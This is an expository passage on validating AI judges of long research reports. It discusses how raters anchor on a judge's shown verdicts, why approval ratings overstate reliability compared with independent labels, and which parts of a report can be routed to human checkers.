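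The same counts show why reviewed labels are unsuitable for validating the judge. If claims count only as supported or unsupported, the AI agreed with the experts on 56% of claims before they saw its verdicts and on 81% afterwards, although its accuracy was 73% throughout. Agreement with the independent labels understated the AI's accuracy because the experts had made many mistakes, while agreement with the reviewed labels overstated it because they had adopted its verdicts. The AI had also made 20 of the experts' 28 remaining errors.

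In the DeepMind experiment, too, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised their agreement with it from about 58% to 74% without making the AI more accurate. This resembles anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. An AI judge's score with a written explanation is much more persuasive than a number from a wheel.

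### Asking whether a score is reasonable

In some validation studies, raters see the judge's verdict and say only whether it is acceptable. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Tale of Two Graphs* to check the judge that scored DualGraph, a research agent that keeps a map of the information it has gathered separate from the outline of its report. They took ten reports on *DeepResearch Bench* tasks, five by DualGraph and five by OpenAI's research agent. Five annotators read the reports and marked the judge's score and reasoning on 254 criteria as "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

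The five annotators approved 1,238 of 1,270 judgements (97.5%). All five approved the judge's verdict on 225 criteria (88.6%), and their agreement was 0.95 by Gwet's AC1. Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

It is weak evidence, because someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may still find an 8 reasonable. The annotators also did not have to form their own view, and the judge's argument could have influenced them, as may have happened with the graders of business cases.

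The annotators raised only 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one of the five annotators objected. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, would be between 0.02 and 0.07. The annotators accepted nearly all the scores but rarely agreed on which ones were unreasonable. AC1 does not reflect this, just as it did not reflect the weakness of the judge that passed every report unread. The study provides little evidence that the annotators could find the judge's serious mistakes, if it made any.

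Agreement is lower in studies that collect independent labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators decided for themselves whether 90 responses broke a given rule. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *PremiseCheck* (2026), which concerns fact-checking of peer reviews, two authors classified 178 review comments without seeing GPT-5.5's labels or each other's. Kappa was 0.70 between the two authors, and 0.76 and 0.77 between each of them and GPT-5.5.

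Raters in these studies judged different material, so the gap between 97.5% and 86.7% does not measure the effect of showing raters the judge's verdict. But the independent labels, unlike approval ratings, allow a comparison between the judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other.

After saving raters' independent labels, a developer could show them the judge's verdict and reasoning and record every change. The developer could use the first labels to measure agreement with the judge, and the changes to help separate the raters' oversights from the judge's errors. As with Hwang and colleagues' near-experts, though, a changed label does not prove an oversight. Claims with known answers can help show whether raters were right to switch.

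### Which parts of a report can go to a person

Checking single factual claims is the easiest part of rating a long report to divide between people and an AI. The AI can check every claim, decide the ones it is confident about and pass the rest to people with the relevant quotations. *DeepFact* suggests that experts can use such help on difficult claims, although its reviewers saw the AI's verdict as well as its evidence.

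However, checking the sentences that the AI hands over can still take hours. If a report had 400 sentences and the AI handed over the same share as in the DeepMind experiment, a person would receive about 58. At the pace of the raters in the repeated evidence experiment, checking them once would take nearly four hours, and a majority vote of five would take about 20 hours. If the AI's confident verdicts were as accurate as in that experiment, about 26 of the remaining 342 verdicts would be wrong. Research reports often contain harder claims than chat answers, so the time and the number of errors could be higher.

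One person's verdict may not settle a difficult claim. Experts who checked claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had low agreement (Krippendorff's α of 0.39). More senior experts decided the final labels.

An AI judge can't refer omissions to a person this way because there is no sentence for it to be uncertain about. A rubric partly solves this by turning an expected point into a criterion, such as whether the report discusses a drug's side effects. The judge can then send that criterion to a person if it is uncertain. But if whoever wrote the rubric also overlooked the side effects, neither the judge nor the person will be asked to check for them.

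Structure and consistency depend on how the parts of the report fit together. Two sections may each cite a genuine source for a market's size but define the market differently. Each sentence could pass a check on its own, and a person shown only one of them would not notice the conflict. The AI could look for such pairs, but people would be shown only the ones it flagged as possible conflicts.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues observed a similar failure when they had GPT-5-mini split questions into smaller tasks and send the uncertain ones to people. This seemed to help on questions about long passages, though the sample was small. It did not help on deception detection. The AI turned a conversation about gardening into questions about the gardening advice and included none about whether the speaker was being deceptive, so people could answer every question correctly without detecting any deception.

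To reach an overall verdict on a report, a human rater has to decide whether one wrong figure matters more than ten minor omissions, or whether a well-sourced report answers the user's question at all. The rater needs to read the whole report and record an opinion before seeing the AI judge's. After that, the rater can use the judge's list of doubtful claims to decide which sources to open.
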